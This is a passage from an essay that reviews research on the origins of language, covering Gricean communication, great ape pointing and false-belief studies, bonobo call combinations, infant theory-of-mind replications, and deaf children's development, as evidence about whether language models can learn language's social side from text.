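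Children find it much harder to reason about nested mental states. The philosopher Richard Moore, in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, cites one experiment in which six-year-olds could reason about beliefs about beliefs but five-year-olds could not. In another, 10- and 11-year-olds did slightly better than chance with three levels of nesting and no better than chance with four. Sperber answers that humans have an innate mechanism for handling nested mental states. Moore replies that this only stipulates that evolution solved the problem and doesn't explain how.

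Moore's own solution is to break the communicative intention into two simpler ones. Suppose you are foraging with a companion before language exists. You have found a patch of ground that probably has edible roots under it, but your companion is some distance away and has the digging stick. Pointing won't help if your companion isn't looking. If you jump up and down, your companion may look without realising that you want anything from them. So you first catch their attention in a way that makes clear you want a response from them in particular, and then you point.

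Moore calls the first action an act of address and the second a sign. The act of address makes the intention open, as the communicative intention does in the standard account. Your companion has to think "you want me to attend and respond to your gesture" and then "you want me to look at the ground". Each thought contains a single mental state, and neither is inside the other. Your companion also doesn't need to understand that beliefs can be false, because you are trying to get them to look at something, and they will see the roots when they look.

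In the berries example, Peter likewise needs to realise that Mary wants him to watch her, and then that she wants him to eat the berries. It is harder to see how this would work for a message that calls for no particular action, such as an account of what happened yesterday. Moore accepts that the simplest communicators would have only a small range of messages and that adults sometimes do use the full nested structure. He suggests that language may have given people this ability. Speakers who can say "X saw that the food was gone" can put that sentence inside another one and get "Y saw that X saw that the food was gone", and so on.

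Scott-Phillips and Moore argued about this at the International Cognition and Culture Institute book club. Scott-Phillips thought the theory was sound and that the mistake was to assume nested mental states are difficult. He cited an experiment in which adults coped with seven levels, but Moore objected that adults may manage this because they have language. Scott-Phillips had also cited a study in which children hid their informative intentions, as the dinner guest did, but the youngest were three and could already talk. He agreed that children might pass such tests only after they acquire language, that this would undermine his claims, and that the book should have made this clearer. He had meant to show only that the claims were plausible.

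In *Being ostensive (reply to commentaries on “Expression unleashed”)*, Heintz and Scott-Phillips (2023) explained that they use "mindreading" to mean only the spontaneous recognition of mental states, which they think many species may be capable of. This makes it easier to believe that infants communicate ostensively. It also brings their view closer to Moore's, because the four-level sentence then describes what Mary and Peter have achieved, but not necessarily a thought that either of them has.

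If so, the ability to nest mental states is unlikely to be what set humans apart. Heintz and Scott-Phillips put more weight on the presumption of relevance, the listener's readiness to assume that behaviour openly meant to attract attention is worth attending to. They distinguish this from trust, since Peter can assume that Mary's mime is worth interpreting and still doubt that the berries are safe.

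Any simpler account also has to explain how people communicate about communication. *Gricean metacommunication* points out that quite young children seem to do this. The 30-month-olds who corrected an adult's misunderstanding of their requests may be an example. But children of that age already have some language, so their behavior doesn't show what was possible before language.

### Communication without attributing intentions

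Some critics think even Moore's account requires too much. In the International Cognition and Culture Institute's *Communication without Metapsychology*, Tad Zawidzki retells the berry story without beliefs or intentions. Two people are picking berries together, and each expects the other to share useful information. One makes eye contact, which reliably signals that something informative is coming, and then eats slowly from a new bush. The other considers what this could show that would matter to berry pickers, and concludes that the berries on that bush are edible.

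Zawidzki compares understanding a speaker to doing a crossword. He solves one every morning and knows nothing about the setters' minds, but he knows how words are spelled and what clues usually allude to. He also notes that people understand strangers about as easily as they understand friends, which would be odd if they had to infer a whole set of mental states each time.

Zawidzki's version works best for people who share a culture or are already doing something together. He allows that in unusual cases, such as spies improvising a secret signal, people do have to think about each other's thoughts. His version still requires each partner to keep track of what the other has had the chance to learn. He regards this as tracking observable facts, such as where someone was looking, rather than mind-reading. Others would call it a simple form of theory of mind, and it is close to what infants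 do when they point to an object that an adult didn't see being moved. So part of his disagreement with Scott-Phillips is about what counts as a mental state.

In *Origins of Meaning* (2013), Dorit Bar-On argues that animals can show their states of mind through expressive behaviour without intending to tell anyone about them, and that other animals can recognise these states without reasoning about them. A frightened animal's posture may alert others in this way. In *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought*, she credits infants who cannot yet talk with the same kind of communication, and proposes it as a middle position from which to understand the origins of thought and meaning. Language could then have natural beginnings in creatures that never had the intentions Grice described.

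In *Expression unleashed*, Heintz and Scott-Phillips propose an evolutionary path that includes a stage at which individuals inform one another without making their intentions open. They borrow Bar-On's phrase "going Gricean" for the change that came next. For example, a person may scream simply because something is frightening, but can also scream on purpose to let others know that it is. Heintz and Scott-Phillips count only the deliberate scream as ostensive.

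Their disagreement with Bar-On is therefore about how far expressive behaviour could have gone towards language before that change. Włodarczyk (2021), in *Limitations of Non-Gricean Approaches to the Evolution of Human Communicative Abilities*, objects that accounts like Bar-On's concentrate on what expressive behaviour is for and neglect the mechanisms behind it and how they develop. Włodarczyk also thinks they cannot explain how two individuals came to communicate about a third thing. This gap is serious because a fearful posture depends on being afraid, whereas people mostly talk about things other than what they are feeling at the time.

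In *'Pragmatics First'*, Bar-On traces a disagreement about whether animal communication and language are continuous to two common ideas of how context affects meaning, and argues that neither is suitable for explaining where language came from. If it is enough that the same call has different effects in different situations, there is plenty of continuity between monkey communication and language. There is a sharp break if the audience has to reason about the caller's intentions. *What is Animal Communication?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about definitions. A definition broad enough to cover both animals and humans can show that their communication is continuous, but research on the evolution of language gains more from looking for the particular psychological abilities they share.

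### Whether nested intentions need grammar

The linguist Robyn Carston accepts most of relevance theory but thinks Heintz and Scott-Phillips have the order wrong. In *No unleashed expression without language* (2023), she argues that ostensive communication depends on recursion, the ability to put a structure inside another of the same kind, and that recursion belongs to language. By "language" she means a system for combining thoughts, which people could have had before they spoke or signed. She can therefore agree that ostensive communication came before English or any other public language, but she claims that something like Merge, the operation Berwick and Chomsky consider decisive, came earlier still.

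Carston argues that speakers can intend to inform others about anything only if they can think about anything, which requires a mental system that can combine concepts without limit. In her view, Heintz and Scott-Phillips explain how people came to express their thoughts, but not how they came to have such a wide range of thoughts.

Heintz and Scott-Phillips reply that having thoughts and expressing them are separate problems. All mammals must represent food and sex in some way, yet not all of them communicate about these things. They argue that the problem to explain is how communication about so many subjects could survive the temptation to deceive. They also see no reason to assume that thought was very limited before language. The mammal example shows that a species can have thoughts it never expresses, but not that it could have an unlimited range of thoughts without recursion, so Carston's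 question about where that range came from remains open.

Her other argument is that Mary's communicative intention, as described in the four-level sentence, is already recursive because it has an intention inside a belief inside another intention. Heintz and Scott-Phillips agree that ostensive communication requires some capacity for recursion but deny that it has to come from language. They argue that vision has it too. When people look at Xs arranged in blocks of three by two, with the blocks also arranged three by two, they see groups within groups, and the pattern could continue indefinitely. Recursion might have evolved first in vision or some other ability and later been used to understand minds.

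This shows that recursion is not found only in language, but it doesn't show that vision could have supplied the kind Carston has in mind. Peter's belief is about Mary's intention, whereas a block of Xs only contains smaller blocks. Moore's account offers a simpler reply. If early communicators needed only two separate thoughts, one about being addressed and one about what the other person wanted, they could communicate without recursion, and nested intentions could have come later with language.

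Heintz and Scott-Phillips can use this reply only if they drop the requirement that communicators have the four-level structure in mind. The social account would survive, but it would rest on the more modest abilities of getting someone's attention, showing them something, and expecting others to do the same for good reason. Whether these abilities are rare enough to make premise 2 true depends on how many of them other apes have.

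## How much of this great apes can do

If the rare part of language was social (premise 2 of the argument about AI), our closest relatives should lack some social ability or motive that human infants have. Psychologists have tested great apes, mainly chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, for this difference. They found that the apes understand more than many researchers expected, especially when they can get food.

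### Apes and two-year-olds on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in African sanctuaries and an Indonesian care centre, and had grown up in close contact with people. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger, and the other six were social.

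Children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical trials right, and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. Herrmann and colleagues reasoned that greater general intelligence should have put the children ahead on both kinds of task, and concluded that humans have specialised social skills.

| Social task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
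|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a person's signals to find a reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Choosing a gesture that suits the person's attention | 59% | 34% | 26% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

Learning from a demonstration accounts for much of the children's lead over the chimpanzees in the social score. Only three trials tested this skill, but they make up a third of the score. Without them, the lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. Apes did as well as children at gesturing to request a reward.

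The children also beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes, including one in which a noise revealed where the reward was. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's mental states. The children had also been talking for about a year, so some of their social skill may have come from language, and any that did can't explain how language began.

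### Following a helpful point

In the object-choice task, apes look for food in the same kind of hiding game that 14-month-olds passed by following an adult's point to a bucket. Apes have usually done badly at it, even though captive apes often point for people without training. Tomasello and others took this to mean that apes don't understand that someone might point in order to inform them.

The way researchers run the task may partly explain the apes' poor results. Clark, Elsherif and Leavens (2019), in *Ontogeny vs. phylogeny in primate/canid comparisons*, reviewed experiments on 2,534 dogs and primates to find out why dogs seemed to do so much better. Experimenters usually test apes through the bars of a cage, but test dogs with no barrier. When one team put a fence between dogs and the experimenter, the dogs' success fell by 31%. Apes raised with a lot of human contact also did better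 than apes from institutions. These findings undermine the comparison with dogs more than the one with children, since the children in the 2007 study also sat behind a window. The comparison with children is still uneven, though, because German two-year-olds have seen far more pointing than sanctuary chimpanzees have.

Allritz, Bohn and colleagues (2026), in *Captive great apes follow human pointing gestures*, tested apes with gestures the animals were likely to know. They watched how keepers pointed for their apes and based five gestures on what they saw. They then tested 39 apes of four species over 240 trials, and the apes followed the points. Some gestures had extra movement towards the target, and others did more to show that the gesture was a message, but neither addition helped much.

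Allritz and colleagues infer that apes have only a limited understanding of what a pointing gesture refers to or the intention behind it. This inference is not secure, because an ape that already understood an ordinary point would also gain little from a more emphatic one. But the experiment shows that failure to follow a point does not reliably distinguish other apes from humans.

### Predicting where someone will search

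Researchers can't ask an ape where Sally will look for her marble, so Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, showed apes short films and used an eye-tracker to record where they looked.

In one film, a man searched for an apelike character called King Kong, who had hidden in one of two haystacks. King Kong moved to the other haystack and later ran away. Some apes saw a version in which the man watched King Kong change haystacks, so he should have expected to find him in the second one. Others saw a version in which the man was away during the change, so he should have expected to find King Kong in the first. The man then came back and walked towards a point between the haystacks, without showing which he would choose. An ape could not get both versions right by always looking at the first hiding place, or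 always at the last.

Of the 40 apes, 30 looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached, and 20 of those looked first at the one where he should have expected to find King Kong. That could be chance (p = 0.098). In a second film, King Kong stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes. Of the 22 apes that looked at either box, 17 looked first at the one where the man should have expected to find the stone (p = 0.016). The evidence was stronger when the researchers combined the results for the 29 apes that saw both films (p = 0.001).

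An ape could also succeed by following a rule that people search for things where they last saw them, without knowing what a belief is. Krupenye and colleagues admit that every test of this design has this weakness, but reply that a rule about behaviour cannot easily explain other experiments, in which apes seem to have used their own experience of a barrier to judge whether someone else could see through it.

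*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence that apes can act on their expectations of what a mistaken person will do. In its test, which one-year-old infants pass, apes helped a person differently depending on whether the person's belief was true or false. Apes had failed several earlier tests in which they had to choose a container, which suggested that they might have such expectations without being able to act on them.

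### Three bonobos and a partner who did not know

These experiments leave open whether apes communicate differently with someone who doesn't know something. Earlier evidence from wild chimpanzees hinted that they do. Chimpanzees that had found a snake gave more alarm calls when group members nearby had not yet noticed it. But a frightened animal may simply call more, or respond to how the others are behaving.

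Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, removed the danger and controlled what the partner did. They tested three captive male bonobos, Nyota (aged 25), Kanzi (43) and Teco (13). Each sat across a table from a man while a second experimenter hid food under one of three upturned cups between them. The bonobo always saw where the food went. In the first phase the man saw it too, and he always revealed the food, so the bonobos could learn that he would help and that they didn't need to point.

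In the test trials, the experimenters put a barrier between the man and the cups while the food was being hidden. On some trials the barrier had a window, and on others it was opaque. After they removed it, the man waited ten seconds, whether or not the bonobo pointed. During that time he looked over the cups and said, "Hmm, where is the [item]?" He did this even when he knew the answer, so his behaviour gave no clue to the kind of trial. Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind.

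The odds that a bonobo would point were about 3.4 times as high when their human partner had not seen the food hidden, although the plausible range is 1.5 to 8. Slashdot's *Bonobos Can Tell When They Know Something You Don't* reports that they pointed in roughly 20% more trials. They also pointed about 1.5 seconds sooner. The frequency and speed results overlap, because Townrow and Krupenye assigned the maximum response time to trials without a point. When the bonobos did point, they chose the right cup more often than chance. One bonobo, Nyota, also pointed more when an ignorant partner was there than when nobody was, so he wasn't just reaching for the food.

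The sample was only three bonobos, and the effect may not hold for all of them. Catherine Crockford, who led the snake research, told Michigan Public (2025) that "at least two of three bonobos" communicated more with an ignorant partner.

The psychologist Tibor Tauzin thinks the bonobos may have learned when pointing helped them get food. In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (2025), he points out that the first phase taught them that they would get food without pointing if the man had watched it being hidden. The trials with a window were much the same, so the bonobos may have carried on as before. On the other trials, a bonobo that did not point got the food only a third of the time, which gave it a reason to start pointing.

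Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the test, but the bonobos could have learned this beforehand. Even if Tauzin's explanation is right, they would still have had to notice whether the man could see the cups, because both barriers were new to them. They would be tracking what he had seen, though not necessarily what he knew.

Tauzin also cites earlier experiments on a larger number of apes, reported in *Context-sensitive adjustment of pointing in great apes* (Tauzin, Bohn and colleagues, 2020). The apes adjusted how they pointed in a new situation without practice. But unlike infants in a similar study, they did not use the adjustment to give an ignorant partner more useful information. Townrow and Krupenye suggest that apes in such experiments are used to people who already know where the food is, so they only have to point clearly.

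Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to influence what the man did, but not that they thought he was ignorant. They ask the reader to imagine being chained in a dungeon, with the key outside the window, when a stranger walks past. You would bang on the window and point at the key, even with no idea what the stranger knew. Similarly, the bonobos may have expected the man to find the food when he had seen it hidden, and had no expectation about what he would do when he hadn't.

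Royka and Santos propose telling the two apart by testing whether apes have specific expectations about what an ignorant person will do. An ape that understands ignorance should expect the person to look for information. It should also be surprised if the person finds a reward among 50 possible places on the first try.

In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye suggest that the bonobos may have pointed because they predicted that the man would probably fail. They think this fits better with the evidence that apes can track false beliefs. But they agree that their experiment cannot rule out the simpler explanation, and they endorse the proposed tests.

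Whichever explanation is right, the bonobos pointed at food they were going to eat. Scientific American noted that it is unclear whether they had any motive beyond getting a treat. By contrast, the 12-month-olds who pointed out a hole-puncher to an adult had nothing obvious to gain from it.

### Whether apes have joint goals

In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups. The researchers who observed them described a driver that chases the prey, blockers that stop it changing direction and an ambusher that cuts off its escape. If the chimpanzees understand these roles, they have a joint goal. Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, doubt that they have one. Each chimpanzee might go to whichever position gives it the best remaining chance of catching the monkey, which would look the same to an observer.

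Tomasello and Moll put more weight on an experiment with three young human-raised chimpanzees. The chimpanzees worked well with a human partner to get food out of an apparatus, but took no interest in games that had no reward beyond playing. When the partner suddenly stopped, none of them tried to get the partner to start again, even when food was at stake. In the same situation, all of the 18- and 24-month-old children tried at least once.

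The same three chimpanzees also took part in a test of whether they could swap roles. A person held out a plate for the chimpanzee to put a toy on, then handed over the plate and held up the toy. Two of the chimpanzees held out the plate at some point, but only after encouragement and without looking at the person's face. Some 12-month-old infants held out a basket unprompted while looking up at the adult.

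Studies of three chimpanzees or three bonobos are too small to show whether a whole species has an ability. Other researchers have since reported apes that did try to re-engage a partner who had stopped taking part, using gestures, calls, gaze and posture. They regard this as a sign of joint commitment. Some also think apes repair misunderstandings by repeating or changing a signal that has not worked.

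These observations weaken the claim that apes never treat an activity as shared. Trying to restart an activity shows that an ape wants to continue it with that partner, but an ape that enjoys being groomed could want that whether or not it thinks the partner owes it anything. A protest like that of a friend left behind on a walk would be better evidence of commitment.

Joint attention raises a similar problem. Apes follow gaze, and the bonobos kept track of what their partner could see, but an animal can do both without sharing attention. A well-timed look at the partner's face is one of the few signs of shared attention that psychologists can measure, and the chimpanzees did not give one when they held out the plate.

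Apes sometimes help. Tomasello and Moll describe young chimpanzees that fetched an object for a person who was straining to reach it. But they did not help when the person had a different problem, such as a physical obstacle, whereas 18-month-old children opened a cabinet for an adult whose hands were full of books. In two other studies, chimpanzees did not help another chimpanzee get food when they could. Tomasello and Moll think food is a poor test of helpfulness, because apes usually compete for it.

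### What bonobos do with pairs of calls

A syntax-first account predicts that apes cannot build larger meanings out of smaller ones the way grammar does. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) tested part of this prediction in the wild in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*. Compositionality is the capacity to combine meaningful units into a larger meaningful whole. It is trivial if the meanings of the parts are just added together, and nontrivial if one part changes the meaning of the other. "Bad dancer" is nontrivial because "bad" describes how the person dances, not the person.

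Mélissa Berthet spent five months recording wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each of 700 recordings, she noted about 300 details of the situation, such as what the caller was doing and how others reacted. The researchers used these details to place every call on a map, with calls from similar situations close together. The method comes from linguistics, where it is used to estimate a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs.

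In ScienceAlert's *Bonobo communication reveals a stunning kinship to human speech*, the researchers give three conditions for a pair of calls to be compositional. The two calls must differ in meaning, the pair must mean something different from either, and its meaning must derive from theirs. Four pairs met these conditions, and three were nontrivial, according to Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*. One pair is a high hoot, which bonobos use to get the attention of others far away, followed by a low hoot, which they make when excited. Berthet suggested to The New York Times (2025) that together they mean something like "Pay attention to me because I am in distress."

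Simon Townsend's group had earlier tested a pair of chimpanzee calls, one for alarm and one for summoning others. Chimpanzees often gave both when the researchers pulled a fake snake across their path. When they played back the pair, chimpanzees looked towards the loudspeaker for almost a minute, compared with a few seconds for either call alone. No comparable playback experiment supports the bonobo result, which depends on inferring meaning from context.

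The computational linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld points out that the pairs of bonobo calls could be idioms, like "break a leg", whose meaning does not come from their parts. The researchers think this unlikely, because each pair's meaning was related to the meanings of its calls. Thom Scott-Phillips objects that bacteria signal to one another with combinations of molecules, which he thinks would meet most of the same criteria. If so, the bonobos may be using a code that has some combined signals with no more intention to inform than bacteria have.

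Defenders of Merge set a higher standard than the bonobo researchers do. According to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, they require nesting without limit, whereas Townsend and colleagues require only that the parts have meaning and that the meaning of the whole depends on them. Townsend and colleagues argue that human language also contains flat expressions, such as "duck and cover". A two-call pair meets their standard but not the Merge standard, because a rule that joins two calls and then stops would be enough to produce it.

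The neurobiologist Johan Bolhuis therefore told The New York Times that the findings "don't tell us anything about the evolution of language". This goes too far, because if the common ancestor of humans and bonobos already combined meanings, as the researchers infer, then that ability was not what changed in the human lineage. The syntax-first account can still say that the change was unlimited nesting, which nobody has found in apes. But it now has less to explain, and a gradual path from pairs of calls to limited nesting to full syntax looks somewhat more plausible.

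### Ability, motive or degree

Tomasello and Moll challenge anyone who thinks apes are nearly human in these respects to explain why, if apes share intentions, they have no culture like ours. Human societies depend on complex technologies, symbols and institutions, and those of other primates do not.

The size of the cultural gap between humans and apes is a poor measure of the gap in ability. Tomasello and Moll themselves say that culture accumulates over generations, and that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think much like an ape. A modest difference in how readily individuals learn from one another could therefore produce an enormous difference in culture after thousands of years. Herrmann and colleagues found a large difference in this skill. Apes could have a fair capacity for joint goals and still build up little culture because they copy each other poorly.

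In most of the other abilities, apes seem to differ from children in degree. They follow points, keep track of what others have seen and show some sign of anticipating their mistakes, though less reliably than children do, and simpler explanations haven't been ruled out. They also ask for things about as well as two-year-olds do.

Apes differ most sharply from humans in their motive to communicate. Infants point things out to adults even when they have nothing to gain, and apes almost never do this for people or for each other. The best exception is the chimpanzees that warned others about a snake, but danger is unusual, and a species that shared information only in emergencies would have little use for words. A missing motive also fits the finding that apes communicate best when it gets them food. But it doesn't explain why apes in the object-choice task often failed to use a helpful signal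 when they had good reason to use it.

This weakens premise 2. The evidence from apes gives little support to the idea that theory of mind was the rare part of language. It gives more support to the idea that the rare part was a readiness to inform others and learn from them, but it cannot show that this readiness was rarer than grammar, because apes also lack grammar's unlimited nesting.

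## Whether theory of mind comes before language or from it

Great apes have no language but keep track of what others have seen, so at least part of theory of mind does not depend on language. Understanding false beliefs might depend on it. Most three-year-olds fail the Sally–Anne task, which tests this understanding, although they have been talking for about two years. Children usually pass it at around four. They may need time to mature, or they may learn about beliefs from language.

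The answer affects premise 3 of the argument about AI, that text does not supply the social part of language. If children learn from language that people can be mistaken, text probably contains some of the lessons, and a machine could learn from them too. If children need theory of mind before they can learn a language, text might only record the results of having it. A model might still work backwards from those results, as models did with grammar, but there would be less reason to expect that. The order also matters for premise 2, because theory of mind can't have made language possible if people get it from language.

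### Infants who seem to expect mistakes

Three-year-olds might understand false beliefs and fail the Sally–Anne task only because the story and the question are hard to follow. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, therefore tested 56 infants without words. An actor hid a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and reached into it twice more. The toy then moved by itself to a yellow box. Some infants saw the actor watch this through an opening, while others saw it happen with the opening shut, so the actor could not see it. Finally, the actor reached into one box and stopped.

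Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. When an actor did not see a toy move from a green box to a yellow one, infants looked longer if she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was. In another version, she saw the toy go into the yellow box but missed its return to the green one, and infants looked longer if she reached into the green box. This result shows that they did not just expect her to keep reaching into the same box. There were only seven infants in each of the eight groups, but the pattern was the same whichever box she believed the toy was in.

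Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that infants have a rudimentary understanding that beliefs can be wrong. They considered a simpler explanation, that infants expect people to search for an object where they last saw it, which is also the main alternative explanation for the apes' success. They preferred their own explanation partly because, in other experiments of theirs, infants predicted where an actor would search even when she had to infer the toy's location. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has suggested an even simpler explanation, that the infants may have looked longer at whichever reach looked more novel after what they had just watched, without considering what the actor had seen.

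Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action anticipation through attribution of false belief by 2 year olds*, used an eye-tracker to test whether 25-month-olds would predict a mistaken action before it happened. A woman stood behind a panel with two windows and a box below each. In the practice trials, a puppet hid a ball in one box, a light and a sound signalled that she was about to act, and she reached through the window above the ball. In the test, the puppet took the ball away while her back was turned, so infants could not succeed by looking at where it really was. Most looked at the window above the box where she would have thought the ball was. But this result came from only 20 of the 36 infants tested. The researchers left out the other 16, most of them because they had not looked at the correct window during the practice trials.

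### What happened when other laboratories repeated the tests

Two of the original researchers later joined a much larger attempt to repeat the 2007 experiment with the same films. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. Of these, 49 met the original criteria, and 22 of those 49 looked first to the correct side, no better than chance.

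Even in the second practice trial, when the woman knew where the ball was, only 54% of the 90 children who paid enough attention looked to the correct side. If the films do not get children to predict an action, they cannot show whether children predict it from a false belief. Kampis and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about whether infants have theory of mind, but they stopped treating the 2007 result as evidence that infants do.

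Other attempts to repeat these findings also failed:

- Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, tried the 2007 test with 48 young children and then with another 78. Neither group showed the original effect.
- Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of test. The children did not show the expected effect when the researchers measured where they looked in anticipation, or when they had to interact with a mistaken person.
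- Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) measured how long 18-month-olds looked at actions based on false beliefs. The infants seemed to have no clear expectation about what a mistaken person would do.

Powell and colleagues suggest that infants of this age may track whether someone knows something but not consistently track what a mistaken person believes.

These failures are also a reason for caution about the result with apes, because the King Kong films are a newer version of the 2007 test. The result could still be sound, but it relies on the same assumption that a viewer's first look shows what the viewer expects to happen.

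Some evidence still suggests that toddlers can take false beliefs into account. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, showed 118 toddlers aged 15 months scenes in which two characters each opened a box for someone who wanted a particular toy. The toys had changed places, and in some scenes neither character had seen this. The toddlers judged the characters by which toy each would have expected to find, not simply by which one produced the right toy.

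### The ManyBabies test of knowledge and ignorance

*Do infants understand false beliefs?*, a reply by sceptics to defenders of the infant evidence, called the question open and asked researchers on both sides to investigate it together. The ManyBabies 2 collaboration did so, with members including Renée Baillargeon, who had run the 2005 experiment, and Hannes Rakoczy, whose group had reported failed replications. They began with a simpler question than false belief: whether toddlers expect someone who knows where an object is to act differently from someone who does not.

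*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the final result for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025), a dissertation by a member of the collaboration, describes the method. Participants watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse, which ran through a tunnel with two exits and hid in one of two boxes. In the test, the mouse moved from one box to the other while the bear either watched or was away. The bear then entered the tunnel, and the researchers recorded for four seconds how participants divided their looking between the exits.

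| | Bear knew where the mouse was | Bear did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The percentages are the estimated share of this looking that went to the exit on the mouse's side. As predicted, adults expected the bear to come out near the mouse only if it had seen where the mouse went. Toddlers looked towards the mouse's side in both cases, and did so more when the bear did not know, the reverse of the prediction.

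Nobody has a good explanation for this yet. Neither the toddlers' age nor how well they had anticipated the bear's movements during practice made a clear difference. They may have had too much to follow. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults often looked back and forth between it and the watching bear, whereas toddlers mostly watched the mouse. Or toddlers may have forgotten the first box, because the interval between the mouse's first hiding and the bear's search was slightly longer when the bear did not know.

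Toddlers may still be able to tell knowledge from ignorance. Even 12-month-olds took account of what an adult had seen when they pointed, and Zimmer cites this and similar evidence as a reason to suspect that the film was the problem. But if over 500 toddlers did not show this simpler distinction in this kind of test, it is hard to rely on smaller studies of the same kind as evidence that toddlers understand false beliefs.

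Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) try to reconcile the evidence by proposing that toddlers first understand beliefs practically, when they are dealing with a mistaken person face to face. In their account, children cannot step back and judge that a person's view of the world is wrong, or predict what a mistaken person will do, until preschool age. This would explain why infants do better when they point for someone than when they watch a cartoon. However, Dörrenberg and colleagues could not replicate an interactive test that should have worked if this account were right.

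### How a sentence could teach a child about beliefs

The psychologist Jill de Villiers has argued that children get the ability to reason about false beliefs from a particular kind of sentence. In "She thinks that the marble is in the basket", the words after "that" form a complement, a sentence inside another sentence. If Anne has moved the marble, the complement is false, but the whole sentence may still be true. A child who masters such sentences has a way to represent a false claim as somebody's view without accepting it. De Villiers's view is close to Moore's suggestion that language gave people nested thoughts, and nearly the opposite of Carston's view that people needed recursion before they could communicate openly.

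According to *Theory of mind in SLI revisited*, this theory predicts that children in all groups who master complements should succeed on false-belief tasks, including those that use few words. This prediction helps test whether language matters for more than following the experimenter's instructions.

Toddlers start to learn what words like "think" imply well before they pass the Sally–Anne task. In another experiment Zimmer describes, a narrator said that one character "knows" a hidden object is in one box and that another "thinks" it is in the other. Children of 27 months tended to look at the box chosen by the character who knew, although their preference switched once the narrator asked where the object was. They evidently noticed a difference between the verbs, but they could do so without understanding what a false belief is.

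### Evidence from deaf children and adults

Most children acquire language and theory of mind over the same years, so it is hard to tell which depends on which. Deaf children make it possible to separate the two. Those with deaf parents usually grow up with a sign language from birth, while those with hearing parents often have little access to any language in their early years, although they can watch the people around them.

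Schick, Villiers and Hoffmeister (2007), in *Language and theory of mind*, tested 176 deaf children aged nearly four to eight. Those with hearing parents were significantly delayed on theory-of-mind tasks, whether they used spoken English or American Sign Language. *Family Influences on the Cognitive Development of Profoundly Deaf Children* (2013) cites evidence that deaf children of deaf parents develop theory of mind normally, so the delay comes from a lack of people at home who sign well enough to hold a conversation, not from deafness itself.

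*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that language-delayed deaf children's vocabulary and grasp of complements predicted how well they did even on tasks that needed as few words as possible. Their delay is therefore not just a matter of understanding the test. The importance of vocabulary suggests that complements are not the whole explanation, since a child with more words also has more conversations about what people want and think.

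Deaf adults in Nicaragua provide a more extreme case. A new sign language arose there after the country began bringing deaf children together in special schools in the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas followed a small number of its users for two years. Adults who had learned an early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states and did badly on a false-belief task that required little language. Some of them learned more of these signs during the study and got better at understanding false beliefs over the same period. These adults already had decades of social experience, so more time alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

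Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, reached a similar conclusion by studying deaf adults who had never learned a shared language and communicated with their own gestures. These adults had not learned to understand false beliefs, despite a lifetime of watching other people.

The first Nicaraguan signers helped create a language while many of them still did badly on false-belief tasks, which counts against the idea that false-belief understanding made language possible. They may well have had the simpler abilities that Moore describes, such as getting someone's attention and showing them something. People can also fail false-belief tasks and still have some idea of other minds. Deaf Nicaraguans who began to sign after the age of ten have done worse on these tasks, but they could still mention characters' mental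 states when retelling a cartoon.

Other findings conflict with the idea that early language is enough for theory of mind. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing people on more advanced tasks, such as understanding sarcasm. The few who had signed from birth did no better than the other deaf participants. However, the test was probably in writing, which may have put deaf participants at a disadvantage.

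*False belief understanding in deaf children* (Meristo, Surian and Strid, 2024) found that children aged four to eight with cochlear implants passed a false-belief task when they heard it as a story, but did no better than chance on two tasks without words. If language had given them a general understanding of belief, they should have passed all three. They may instead have learned to reason about beliefs that someone puts into words, and had more trouble inferring beliefs from what they saw. A language model could have the same limitation, since its information about people's beliefs comes mainly from descriptions.

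### Training studies and the comparison with reading

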